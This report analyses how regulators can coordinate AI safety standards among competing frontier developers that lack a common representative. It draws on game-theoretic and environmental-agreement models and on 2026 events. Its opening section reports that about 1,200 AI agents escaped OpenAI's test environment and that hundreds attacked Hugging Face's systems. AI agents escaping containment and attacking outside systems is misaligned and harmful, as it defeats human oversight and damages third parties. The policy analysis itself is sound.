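# Coordinating AI safety standards among many developers that lack a common representative

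## The developers, the standards and the missing representative

AI safety standards are requirements on how companies test, secure, release and monitor artificial intelligence models. The few companies that train the most capable models compete with one another and answer to different governments. Coordinating safety standards means getting these companies to accept the same requirements and keep to them. In many industries, a government can negotiate this with a trade association or a licensing body. In advanced AI, nobody can negotiate for all the companies or make them keep to what they agreed.

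The matter became pressing in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents (model-based programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to joint slow-downs, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote a letter, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the companies to work together.

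### Who the developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 most are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but they matter here mainly because they own data centres that others rent. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, among others. Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral AI.

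Observers disagree about how far apart the developers are. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, that the rest will struggle to catch up, and that China is too far behind to threaten the Western lead. A regulator still has to decide which developers count as frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. By that definition, a Chinese company nine months behind the leader is still a frontier developer, and an agreement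 among only American companies would leave it out.

The companies also want different things from an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to models that run on servers under their control, so they can watch how customers use a model and tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot do this, because anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta have all published weights. OpenAI would need some staff to meet a standard on monitoring after release, but the same standard may be impossible to meet for a published model. Testing before release is the only kind of requirement that suits both kinds of developer.

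The developers also fall under different jurisdictions. US law cannot govern how a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model, though it can restrict what that laboratory sells in the United States. The Chinese government is unlikely to see a standard written by US companies as neutral. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to exclude China from the governance of AI. Some developers also depend on cloud companies for computing power. Anthropic rents it from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft among others. All three cloud companies sell their own models and hold stakes in the developers that rent from them. A cloud company could in principle refuse service to a developer that broke an agreement, but it earns less when its customers train less.

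### One requirement in four forms

A safety standard is a requirement for how a developer tests, secures, releases or monitors a model, stated precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. People in these negotiations often call promises and laws standards too, which blurs a useful distinction. The table shows one requirement, testing for cyber misuse before release, in four forms. The wording and numbers are invented.

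| Form | The cyber test in that form | If a developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "An independent evaluator runs the model, without safeguards, on 100 unseen software-attack tasks. If it completes more than 20, the developer holds it back until its safeguards stop 99 in 100 such attempts." | Nothing, until somebody adopts the standard |
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise that no law requires the company to keep | "We will apply this standard to every frontier model before we release it." | Bad press and lost trust |
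| Code of practice: written measures that a company may follow to show that it meets a legal duty | "A company that applies this standard and files the results has met its duty to assess cyber risk." | The developer must prove by other means that it met the duty |
| Law | "No company may release a frontier model that has not passed this test." | A fine or a ban on release |

The first row supplies the content, and the other three attach it to a company. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models belongs in the third row. A commitment, a code or a law can therefore exist with hardly any standard in it. In December 2026, executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia attended the launch of a set of principles at Buckingham Palace. One of them, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026),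 is too vague for an outsider to judge that a company has broken it: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms."

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, US companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, which anyone can check. They also agreed to have "minimum internal standards" by the end of January 2027, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not specify how strict those standards must be.

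OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that voluntary commitments and individual company policies are not enough, and calls for harmonised legal frameworks and durable institutions.

### What a representative would need

A representative is a person or body that developers have authorised to negotiate for them. The word covers three things that can exist separately.

The mandate is what the representative may agree to without going back to its members. A delegate might have authority to accept the cyber test above but not a limit on computing power. Coverage is the share of the relevant developers, or of the risk, that an agreement reaches. These two measures can differ a good deal. An agreement signed by five of six developers may leave out much of the risk if the sixth has the most dangerous model. Power to bind is the representative's ability to make its members keep to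 what it agreed, for instance by fining or expelling them.

Four bodies and agreements come nearest to filling the role for AI.

| Body or agreement | Mandate | Coverage | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | To identify good practice and share information; it does no lobbying | Member firms | None among its stated tasks; members pay its fees and supply its board |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | To write standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders; wider membership is undecided | Undecided |
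| White House accord | None: each company answers for itself | Six US companies, including Meta and Nvidia | A committee of each company's own board reviews compliance |
| Paris text of November 2026 | None: each company signs for itself | Seven companies, including Mistral | No sanctions announced |

The planned Standards Authority best shows the difficulty of coordinating developers that lack a common representative. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that reporting by 李, adds that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The White House let the order stall after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected, and told the three companies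 to agree on standards among themselves first. The same account says the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most open-source developers. The government wanted a counterpart in the industry, but the group it encouraged could not speak for Meta or Nvidia, whose objections had stalled the order.

The Paris text has the only European name among the four, but it has a different gap. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. A national regulator can bind developers by law, without their authorisation, but its power is weaker outside the country's borders.

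### Where the company heads stood in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that the other proposals depended on others taking part, and that parts of them needed government support to be legal.

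Rivals endorsed him within hours. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the posts: Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on pacing the frontier and promised to match the evaluator commitment, Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and pointed to his own July proposal for an industry standards body. (Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, so his endorsement may commit Google to less than it once would have.)

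The three men agree less than the posts suggest. Two months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had compared their written proposals. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, which US brokers fund and a federal agency oversees. It would start with voluntary reviews, which might become conditions for market access. Altman looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposed a US-led forum that certifies countries as well as companies. Amodei's agency would not need a common representative for developers, because a statute applies to everyone in the country. Hassabis would create such a representative, while Altman's plan would have countries do much of the representing.

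Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated approach on 15 September. He wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training and can act on its own (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that companies face heavy liability if their models do harm, and that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions. Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security without asking rivals to do the same. He also supported independent evaluators (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026), and Meta signed the White House accord. He therefore accepts outside checks but rejects the idea that one company should wait for others before acting cautiously. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most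 of the industry, went further and called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

### Why caution is hard to keep up alone

A small model shows what the two camps disagree about. Two developers of equal size, A and B, each either run the full cyber test before release or cut it short. They compete for sales worth 10. If both make the same choice, they split the sales equally. If only one cuts the test short, it reaches the market first and takes 9, leaving 1 for the other. Each release with a shortened test also lowers both developers' results by 2, because an accident exposes both to distrust and hurried laws. Each cell lists A's result first.

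| | B tests in full | B cuts the test short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A cuts the test short** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer 5 each to 1 each. Yet if B tests in full, A gets 7 by cutting and 5 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and −1 by testing. Cutting leaves A better off by 2 in either case, since it brings 4 in extra sales and costs A only 2 in harm, while B bears the other 2 and loses the sales. B's position is the same, so they end at 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In general, cutting corners pays whenever the gain in sales, *g*, exceeds the developer's own share of the harm, *d*. An agreement removes the temptation if a developer that breaks it can expect a penalty larger than *g* − *d*, here 2. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must be larger than 4. (With five developers there is a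 further problem, because some can stay out and profit from the caution of the rest.)

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees the industry in roughly this position: commercial pressure raises the risk of a race to the bottom, and joint testing and shared information could reduce it. Zuckerberg in effect denies that *g* exceeds *d*. Suppose liability and lost customers reduce a careless developer's payoff by another 3. Cutting alone then brings 4 instead of 7, so testing is better whether the rival tests (5 against 4) or cuts (−1 against −2), and no agreement is necessary. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes recruits who told the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Those companies then took more interest in the practice. He still thinks the race to the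 bottom is very real.

Companies' actions suggest that both men are partly right. Meta held back Muse, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so some companies have been cautious without a pact. But Anthropic's own rule bars a newly trained frontier model from helping to build its successors for 14 days, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, though. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that they would mostly burden newcomers, and an established company might ask for them for that reason alone.

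Anthropic has also said, in a statement quoted by Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A developer with the payoffs in the table would not keep that promise, because A gains by carrying on once B has slowed down. Perhaps Anthropic values caution more than the table assumes, in which case proof that its rivals had slowed down would be enough for it to do the same. Outsiders cannot know this, so a negotiator is safer assuming that the promise needs a penalty for breaking it.

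The table also omits gains and losses to anyone but the developers, although hospitals, banks and other people who never agreed to the standard bear much of the damage from a cyberattack. Two developers can both be content with a standard that is still too weak to protect the public.

### The order of decisions

For someone who has to negotiate a standard, the choices depend on one another, and it helps to take them in roughly this order.

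1. Settle the requirement, in words an outsider could check. Who has to join depends on it.
2. Work out the coverage it needs. Three companies can usefully share reports of incidents among themselves. A limit on the pace of training may collapse if one capable developer stays outside as a hold-out.
3. Choose whom to deal with: each developer separately, a neutral drafter who consults them all, or an industry body with a real mandate.
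4. Find out what competition law lets rivals agree on before they meet. A common test is much easier to defend than a joint decision to slow down.
5. Decide what will make developers sign and keep their word. Often this is the legislative threat, meaning the chance that a law follows if talks fail, together with what that law would cost them. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that can discipline its members, is another possibility.
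6. Arrange the checking, usually by an independent evaluator, and settle who pays for it and what access it gets.
7. Plan for the hold-outs. Amodei's own preference is regulation of all US frontier companies, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". That still leaves the developers in China and Europe, and a negotiator who needs them may have to return to the second decision and ask for less.

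## What a regulator can get from developers that negotiate separately

A regulator can still negotiate with each developer separately when developers have no common representative. The result depends on how many developers join and how strict a standard each will accept. Economists have studied both questions for decades, mostly in price cartels and pollution control, and their models are simple enough to work through by hand. All the figures for AI developers below are invented to illustrate the mechanisms.

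### Why only some developers join

A simple example has five equal developers and one standard for testing models. A developer that adopts the standard loses 4 in delay and staff time. Each adoption makes a damaging accident somewhere in the industry less likely, which is worth 1.5 to every developer, including those that haven't adopted the standard. If *k* developers adopt it, each of them gets 1.5*k* − 4 and each of the others gets 1.5*k*.

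| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.5 | – | 17.5 |

No developer joins alone, because it would give up 4 to gain 1.5. If all five join, each gets 3.5, but any one of them could leave and get 6 while the other four continued. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing. A second developer could then leave and get 4.5 instead of 2. The agreement is stable once three members remain. If one of the three left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would give up as well, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. Neither outsider would join, because its payoff would fall from 4.5 to 2.

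This test comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* by d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), who studied firms that set a price together while the rest of the industry follows it. A group is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. They proved that a stable group always exists among a finite number of identical firms. They also proved that outsiders always earn more than members, because members hold back output to keep the price up while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price.

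In one of their examples, the stable group has three firms in any industry of four or more, even an industry of a hundred. Working through the example for five firms shows that each of the three members earns a profit of 0.1374 and would earn 0.1356 if it left. Each outsider earns 0.1510 and would earn 0.1488 if it joined.

Both cases arrive at three by coincidence, and members stay for different reasons in each. A firm that leaves a price cartel pushes the price down, which hurts the firm itself even if the others stay. A developer that leaves the testing agreement saves 4 and loses 1.5, so it gains 2.5 if the others stay. The third member stays only because it expects the other two to quit if it does. If those two would continue anyway, out of conviction or because quitting looks bad, the third would leave and get 3.

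In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) model this collapse among polluting firms. A regulator caps an industry's total emissions and threatens to tax every firm if the industry exceeds the cap. In their two-firm example, each firm emits 10 units and earns 100 if left alone, and the regulator wants a total of 16. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 and earn 64 after paying it. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 and earns 96. If only one volunteers, it must cut to 6 and earns 84, while the other still emits 10 and earns 100. The stable outcome is one volunteer, because that firm would drop from 84 to 64 if it quit, and the other would drop from 100 to 96 if it joined.

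They then tighten the target to 12. A lone volunteer would now keep 36, exactly what it would keep under the tax, so neither firm volunteering is also a stable outcome. The problem is worse for the five developers. An agreement of three is stable, but so is no agreement, because the first to sign alone would lose 2.5. A regulator that approaches developers one at a time may therefore get no agreement, even though three of them would have gained by signing together. It needs to collect signatures that take effect only once three developers have signed.

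In Dawson and Segerson's general result, the stable group is the smallest one whose members are better off joining than facing the tax. For the developers, that is the smallest *k* at which 1.5*k* covers the cost of joining. A less costly standard can therefore attract fewer members and achieve a smaller share of the possible gain. If the standard cost 2, two members would be enough, and the industry would gain 11 out of a possible 27.5. If it cost 7, all five would have to join, and the industry would gain the full 2.5 possible.

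*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concludes that they can do little better than no cooperation when many countries share a resource. Five developers are not many, but the paper's warning about membership still applies. A pact that every developer has signed may be barely worth its cost, or it may require only a standard that costs each developer less than 1.5, which each would have adopted without a pact.

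The cost of checking compliance also changes how many members an agreement needs. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) point out in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that earlier theory had ignored the obvious need to enforce voluntary agreements. Suppose an auditor costs each member 0.6. Three members would now lose 0.1 each, so a stable agreement needs four, which makes it harder to start but larger if it does start.

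In practice, firms do free ride on such agreements. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which found that small and medium-sized firms often free rode when a trade association made the agreement. The agency worried less about the lost pollution reductions than about the agreement's stability. With AI, the lost safety may be the bigger concern, because a small developer with a capable model can matter a great deal.

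### A clause that needs every signature

A negotiator can try to remove the temptation to free-ride by writing that the agreement takes effect only if all five developers sign and ends if any of them leaves. Each developer then chooses between a payoff of 3.5 with the agreement and 0 without it, so all five should sign.

The clause is weak because the other four developers can remove it if one refuses. They would get 0 if they abandoned the agreement and 2 each if they went ahead without the clause, so they would almost certainly go ahead, and the one that refused would get 6. A developer that foresees this has good reason to refuse. Several may refuse at once, each hoping to be the only one outside the agreement, and the talks could then fail altogether.

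Barrett's second model addresses this problem. In it, countries face the same choice repeatedly, and agreements must be renegotiation-proof, meaning that when one country defects, the others must not prefer a new deal to carrying out the punishment. The five-signature clause does not meet that condition. A three-signature clause does, because two developers left on their own would lose money by carrying on with the agreement. A negotiator can therefore credibly insist only on the stable number, which is no improvement.

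An outsider could make a demand for all five signatures believable if it would rather let the deal collapse than accept four. A regulator might announce that it will press for a law unless all five developers sign. But the regulator, like the four developers, would be tempted to settle for four, since testing four developers protects the public better than testing none. A legislature could remove that option by passing a statute that takes effect automatically if any signature is missing on a given date. That would probably work, but a legislature willing to pass such a statute could also write the standard into law.

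Reserving some of the benefits for members is easier. A developer gains 2.5 by leaving if the others continue. If members share incident reports only with each other, and the reports are worth at least 2.5 to each member, that gain disappears and all five developers join. But members have to be willing to withhold safety information from a rival whose accident would hurt them too, and they would probably break that rule in an emergency.

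### How strict a standard each developer accepts

A developer may also sign an agreement to avoid a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator that bargains with one firm while a legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. They show that some agreement always benefits both sides, and that the agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can be as strict as is best for society, but it may not be. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

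Suppose a law of strictness 80 has a 50% chance of passing, and each unit of strictness in an agreement costs a developer 1. Per unit, the law would cost Developer A 25% more than an agreement, perhaps because it prescribes test methods that do not suit A. It would cost Developer B the same as an agreement. Developer C could escape half of the law, for instance by moving some of its work abroad.

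| Developer | Share of the risk | What the law would cost it | Strictest agreement it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 50 |
| B | 35% | 80 | 40 |
| C | 25% | 40 | 20 |

The last column is half of the one before it because the law has an even chance of failing. A regulator can use these ceilings in different ways. To compare the results, we weight the strictness that applies to each developer by that developer's share of the risk, and assume for now that an agreement ends the push for a law.

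- One standard that all three must sign cannot exceed C's ceiling, so it yields 20.
- A separate deal with each developer yields 0.40 × 50 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 39.
- Waiting for the law yields 0.5 × (0.40 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.25 × 40) = 35 in expectation. C counts at 40 because it escapes half.

The joint standard is by far the worst of the three, and the regulator would do better to sign nothing and accept an uncertain outcome. C causes a quarter of the risk but sets the standard for everyone. Manzini and Mariotti (2003), in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, call this the toughest firm principle. In their model, a regulator bargains with several firms, and the firm most opposed to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

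Manzini and Mariotti assume that the regulator dislikes legislating, which would explain why such weak agreements exist. The regulator will accept 20 instead of waiting for 35 only if it counts the political fight over a law as a loss of more than 15. It may even present the weak agreement as a success.

Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, cannot rule out that some voluntary agreements raise compliance costs and leave society worse off. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, describes Hansen's model as one in which a politically biased regulator bargains with a polluter under the threat of legislation from a public-spirited Congress. The regulator and the polluter can then both gain by keeping the matter away from Congress.

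In this example, separate deals beat the law by only 4, all of it from A. In expectation, the law would bring B to 40 and C to 20, exactly what they offer in negotiation. It would bring A to 40, but A accepts 50 because an agreement suits it better. A negotiated deal therefore improves on the law only where it is less burdensome to comply with, and here the regulator gets the entire gain. If A negotiated its commitment down to 45, the total would fall to 37. A regulator should therefore look for developers that have a specific reason to prefer an agreement, such as freedom to choose their own test methods.

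The regulator doesn't need to know which developer is which, even though each has an interest in claiming to be as reluctant as C. It can offer 50 to all three and keep pressing for the law against those that refuse. A signs and contributes 20. B and C refuse, and the law contributes an expected 19 from them. The total is again 39. The regulator has to pick the right offer, but it doesn't need to know any of the three ceilings in advance.

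This works only if A's signature does not weaken the case for a law. Legislators who see the largest developer under contract may lose interest in the others. If the chance of a law fell from 50% to 30%, B and C would contribute only 11.4, and the total would be 31.4, which is worse than waiting. Signing A first and waiting break even at a chance of about 39%. A regulator that begins with the most willing developer may give up its power over the rest, so it should first agree with the legislature that a law will still be needed after one developer signs.

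A developer's unilateral promises can have a similar effect. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, a firm can improve its conduct on its own to head off public policy. This improves welfare if the regulator's only alternative is mandatory regulation, but reduces it if the regulator later chooses a voluntary agreement. So a regulator that plans to negotiate should not assume that a developer's early safety policies improve welfare.

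### Signing to gain time

The ceilings above assume that a developer keeps its word. Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, and Glachant analyzes the case where the only punishment for a breach is to start the legislative process. In that case, a polluter complies if the cost of complying today is no greater than the discounted future cost of obeying the law and lobbying to weaken it.

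In Glachant's model, legislators give some weight, *λ*, to public welfare and some to campaign contributions. Suppose that costs rise with the square of strictness and that the best standard for society is 100. Legislators then set the law at 100*λ*. If *λ* is 0.8, the law is 80, and the polluter spends a quarter as much on lobbying as on compliance. A polluter that cares about next year as much as this year would comply with an agreement of up to 89, stricter than the law, because the agreement saves it the cost of lobbying.

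A less patient polluter will comply only with a weaker agreement. If it values a cost next period at 70% of the same cost today, the most it will comply with falls to 75, which is below what the law would require. At 50%, it falls to 63. Such a polluter may still sign a stricter agreement without intending to comply, because signing postpones the law. Glachant calls this a delaying strategy.

AI developers have particular reasons to be impatient. A few months' lead may bring customers and investment that a later penalty cannot take back, and by the time a law passes, the company may already have replaced the AI model at issue. A regulator can shorten the delay before punishment by setting an early test of good faith, such as a first audit within two months, and by keeping a bill ready. Glachant's model also suggests that lobbying weakens the law and, because the law is the punishment for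 breaking the agreement, makes the agreement easier to break. Glachant concludes that either the agreement or the law can be the better option.

Some evidence suggests that threats matter in practice as well as in theory. Dawson and Segerson report that German energy companies made voluntary agreements under the threat of a carbon tax, and that Norwegian firms did so under the threat of a packaging tax. Boston College's research summary *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* finds that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation had a significant one. Segerson (2018), a review of the theory and evidence, notes that several scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best under a strong threat. All of this evidence concerns pollution, which regulators can often measure. An AI developer's caution is harder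 to measure, so the same threat may achieve less.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

Each model leaves something out, and some of the omissions matter more for AI than they did for pollution.

| Work | What it assumes | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| d'Aspremont and colleagues | Identical firms in a fixed number | No. Developers differ in size and in how they release models, and new ones appear |
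| Barrett | No third party can enforce the agreement | Yes between states. Within one state, a government could |
| Dawson and Segerson | Identical firms, a certain tax if the target fails, and extra effort by one firm that makes up for another | No, on all three points |
| Segerson and Miceli | A fixed chance that a law follows | No. Lobbying, incidents and the agreement itself can change it |
| Manzini and Mariotti | A regulator that dislikes legislating, and talks that end in agreement | The dislike is plausible. The talks may well fail |
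| Glachant | A Congress that passes some law when the regulator asks | No. It may pass nothing |

The most dangerous assumption to carry over from Dawson and Segerson's model to AI is that some firms' extra effort can make up for firms that do less. This works for pollution because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. But if three AI developers test their models twice as thoroughly, that does nothing about a fourth that releases a dangerous model untested. In Dawson and Segerson's model, free riding makes the reduction more expensive, but the industry still meets the target. In AI the industry may miss the target, so a regulator should ask whether the developers most likely to cause harm have joined before it counts how many have.

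Unknown costs are a problem for everyone in the negotiation. Polluters usually know roughly what a filter costs, but a developer may not know what a testing standard will cost until it has trained the model, because the cost depends on the result. If the model passes, the developer loses a few weeks, but if it fails, the developer may have to hold back its most valuable product. A might accept 50 today and discover next spring that the real cost is 90, which would give it a strong reason to break the agreement. It may be safer to agree now on the test, who runs it, and how much delay each result will bring.

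Developers release new models several times a year, and a statute can easily take longer than the interval between releases to draft, pass and bring into force. This delay weakens the threat of legislation. Suppose an agreement would run for three years and the law would bind only in the last of them. Developers would then count the law at a third of its full cost, and A's ceiling would fall from 50 to about 17. The law would also protect the public for only a third of the time, so the ranking of the options would not change, but all of them would be weaker. The standard also weakens as models improve, because a test that was demanding at signature may be trivial two years later. An agreement should therefore specify who updates the tests. Otherwise the developers have to negotiate every update, and C can veto each one.

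Rival states affect C most. The illustration assumes that C can escape half of the law, but a developer based in China could escape nearly all of an American law on training, although it might lose sales in the United States. If C could escape the whole law, it would accept no standard. One standard that all must sign would then yield 0, waiting for the law would yield 30, and separate deals would yield 34, because they lose only C's contribution. This is a strong argument for going ahead without a distant hold-out, provided that A and B do not make their own signatures conditional on C's.

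A developer that fears a foreign rival will say that caution at home gives that rival the market, and its government may agree. The fear also lowers the chance of a domestic law, which none of these models covers. A regulator can test how serious the objection is by asking which parts of the standard the developer would still accept if the foreign rival did nothing. Protecting model weights against theft should still be acceptable, because the developer has its own reasons to keep them from that rival. A limit on training speed probably would not be.

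### Reading the threat in December 2026

In December 2026 the legislative threat differs sharply between Europe and the United States.

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, that puts duties on companies offering general-purpose models there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The remaining uncertainty is whether the Commission would detect a breach and whether it would impose a heavy fine on a large foreign company.

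A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it puts the chance of that fine at 5%, the expected cost is €30 million, and on money alone it would spend up to that amount on compliance. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and losing those customers could cost more than the fine. Other developers will raise their estimates of the chance of a fine if the Commission acts promptly in the first serious case, and lower them if it lets an obvious breach pass.

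The European threat also differs from the industry-wide tax in Dawson and Segerson's model because each developer must meet the legal duty itself, even if its rivals comply. A company that doesn't sign a voluntary code still has to show that it meets the law. It therefore gains much less by free riding on the code's signatories, although it still benefits if their caution prevents an accident.

In the United States, the administration opposes binding federal rules. It let its draft order for a public-private regulator stall and accepted voluntary promises in the White House accord. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when a new Congress sits in January 2027. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. The president, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. State laws on frontier AI already bind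 developers, though Congress could override them.

Suppose a negotiator puts the chance that Congress passes a strict bill at 40%, and the chance that it then gets past the president at 25%. The threat to developers is then a 10% chance of a strict law, not 40%, so the terms in the earlier example shrink accordingly.

| Chance of the law | One standard signed by all | Separate deals | Waiting for the law |
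|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 7.8 | 7 |
| 50% | 20 | 39 | 35 |
| 80% | 32 | 62.4 | 56 |

The order of the three options is the same in every row, so a weak threat gives a regulator no reason to settle for one standard that everybody signs. When the threat is weak, every option yields little, and the regulator may have to offer developers something other than relief from a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, by Lyon and Maxwell, models a sequence in which firms first act on their own to head off legislation, then the government tries to legislate, and if that fails it turns to a voluntary agreement. At that last stage, as Glachant describes their model, the regulator pays a subsidy to firms that take part. For AI, the subsidy might be government contracts or access to public computing power.

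The threat of a law also depends on what each developer thinks of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for legal rules, but wanting a law may make a developer concede less in a separate deal. Suppose A values a law that binds its rivals at 30. The law's net cost to A falls from 100 to 70, so if the law has a 50% chance of passing, A accepts a separate deal of only 35, down from 50. The three deals together now yield 33, which is less than the regulator can expect from waiting for the law. A would accept more in an agreement that also bound its rivals. This might explain Anthropic's repeated appeals for common rules, though it may also have reasons of conscience that payoffs can't capture.

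Meta is the harder case because Mark Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated approach. A regulator would have to rely mostly on the threat of federal action, which is weak at present. Meta is subject to European fines if it offers its models in Europe. A US official who wants Meta to do more than it already does might get further by working with the European Commission on the same tests than by waiting for Congress.

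The 10% estimate could change quickly. A serious accident might win over enough senators, or the president. If the chance rose to 50% by the summer of 2027, the separate deals that yield 7.8 in December would yield 39. A regulator that signs a three-year agreement in December and promises not to seek a law during it would be held to the weaker terms. It would do better to sign for one year, or to reserve the right to reopen the agreement after an accident. A developer that expects the threat to average 30% over three years should accept stricter terms than December's in return for a longer promise, and the regulator can ask each developer separately what it would offer.

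## When a single speaker helps, and whom it helps

A regulator that tires of separate talks with each developer may ask the industry to appoint one speaker. The White House did roughly this in 2026, when it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Companies can sometimes coordinate without a single speaker, though people who make such requests usually assume otherwise. Having one also doesn't always help companies bargain, though many of these people assume it does. Whether a single speaker helps the developers or the regulator depends mostly on how much safety the regulator could get from one developer without the others.

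### How two parties can lose by joining forces

Suppose a regulator and two developers can gain 90 between them if all three agree, and nothing otherwise. An equal split of 30 each is a natural guess. If the developers appoint a single speaker, only two parties negotiate, and an equal split gives each party 45. The developers then get 22.5 each, and their combined share falls from two thirds of the total to half.

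The game theorist John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) builds on the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that a pair that merges gives up one of its two "rights to talk", or chances to make a proposal. In the usual model, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, and if anyone refuses it, the proposer may drop out of the talks. Three separate parties each make a third of the proposals, but if two of them merge, the pair makes only half of the proposals instead of two thirds.

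Vidal-Puga then lets a pair keep both its turns. In his worked example, two of the three parties know different things, which limits what they can achieve as a pair. Merging lowers each one's payoff from about 1.135 to 1.125 if the pair has one turn, but raises it to 1.167 if the pair keeps both. If the two have full information, merging helps them even with one turn. Developers keep a great deal secret from each other, so they probably resemble the pair with different information, which loses by merging if it has only one turn.

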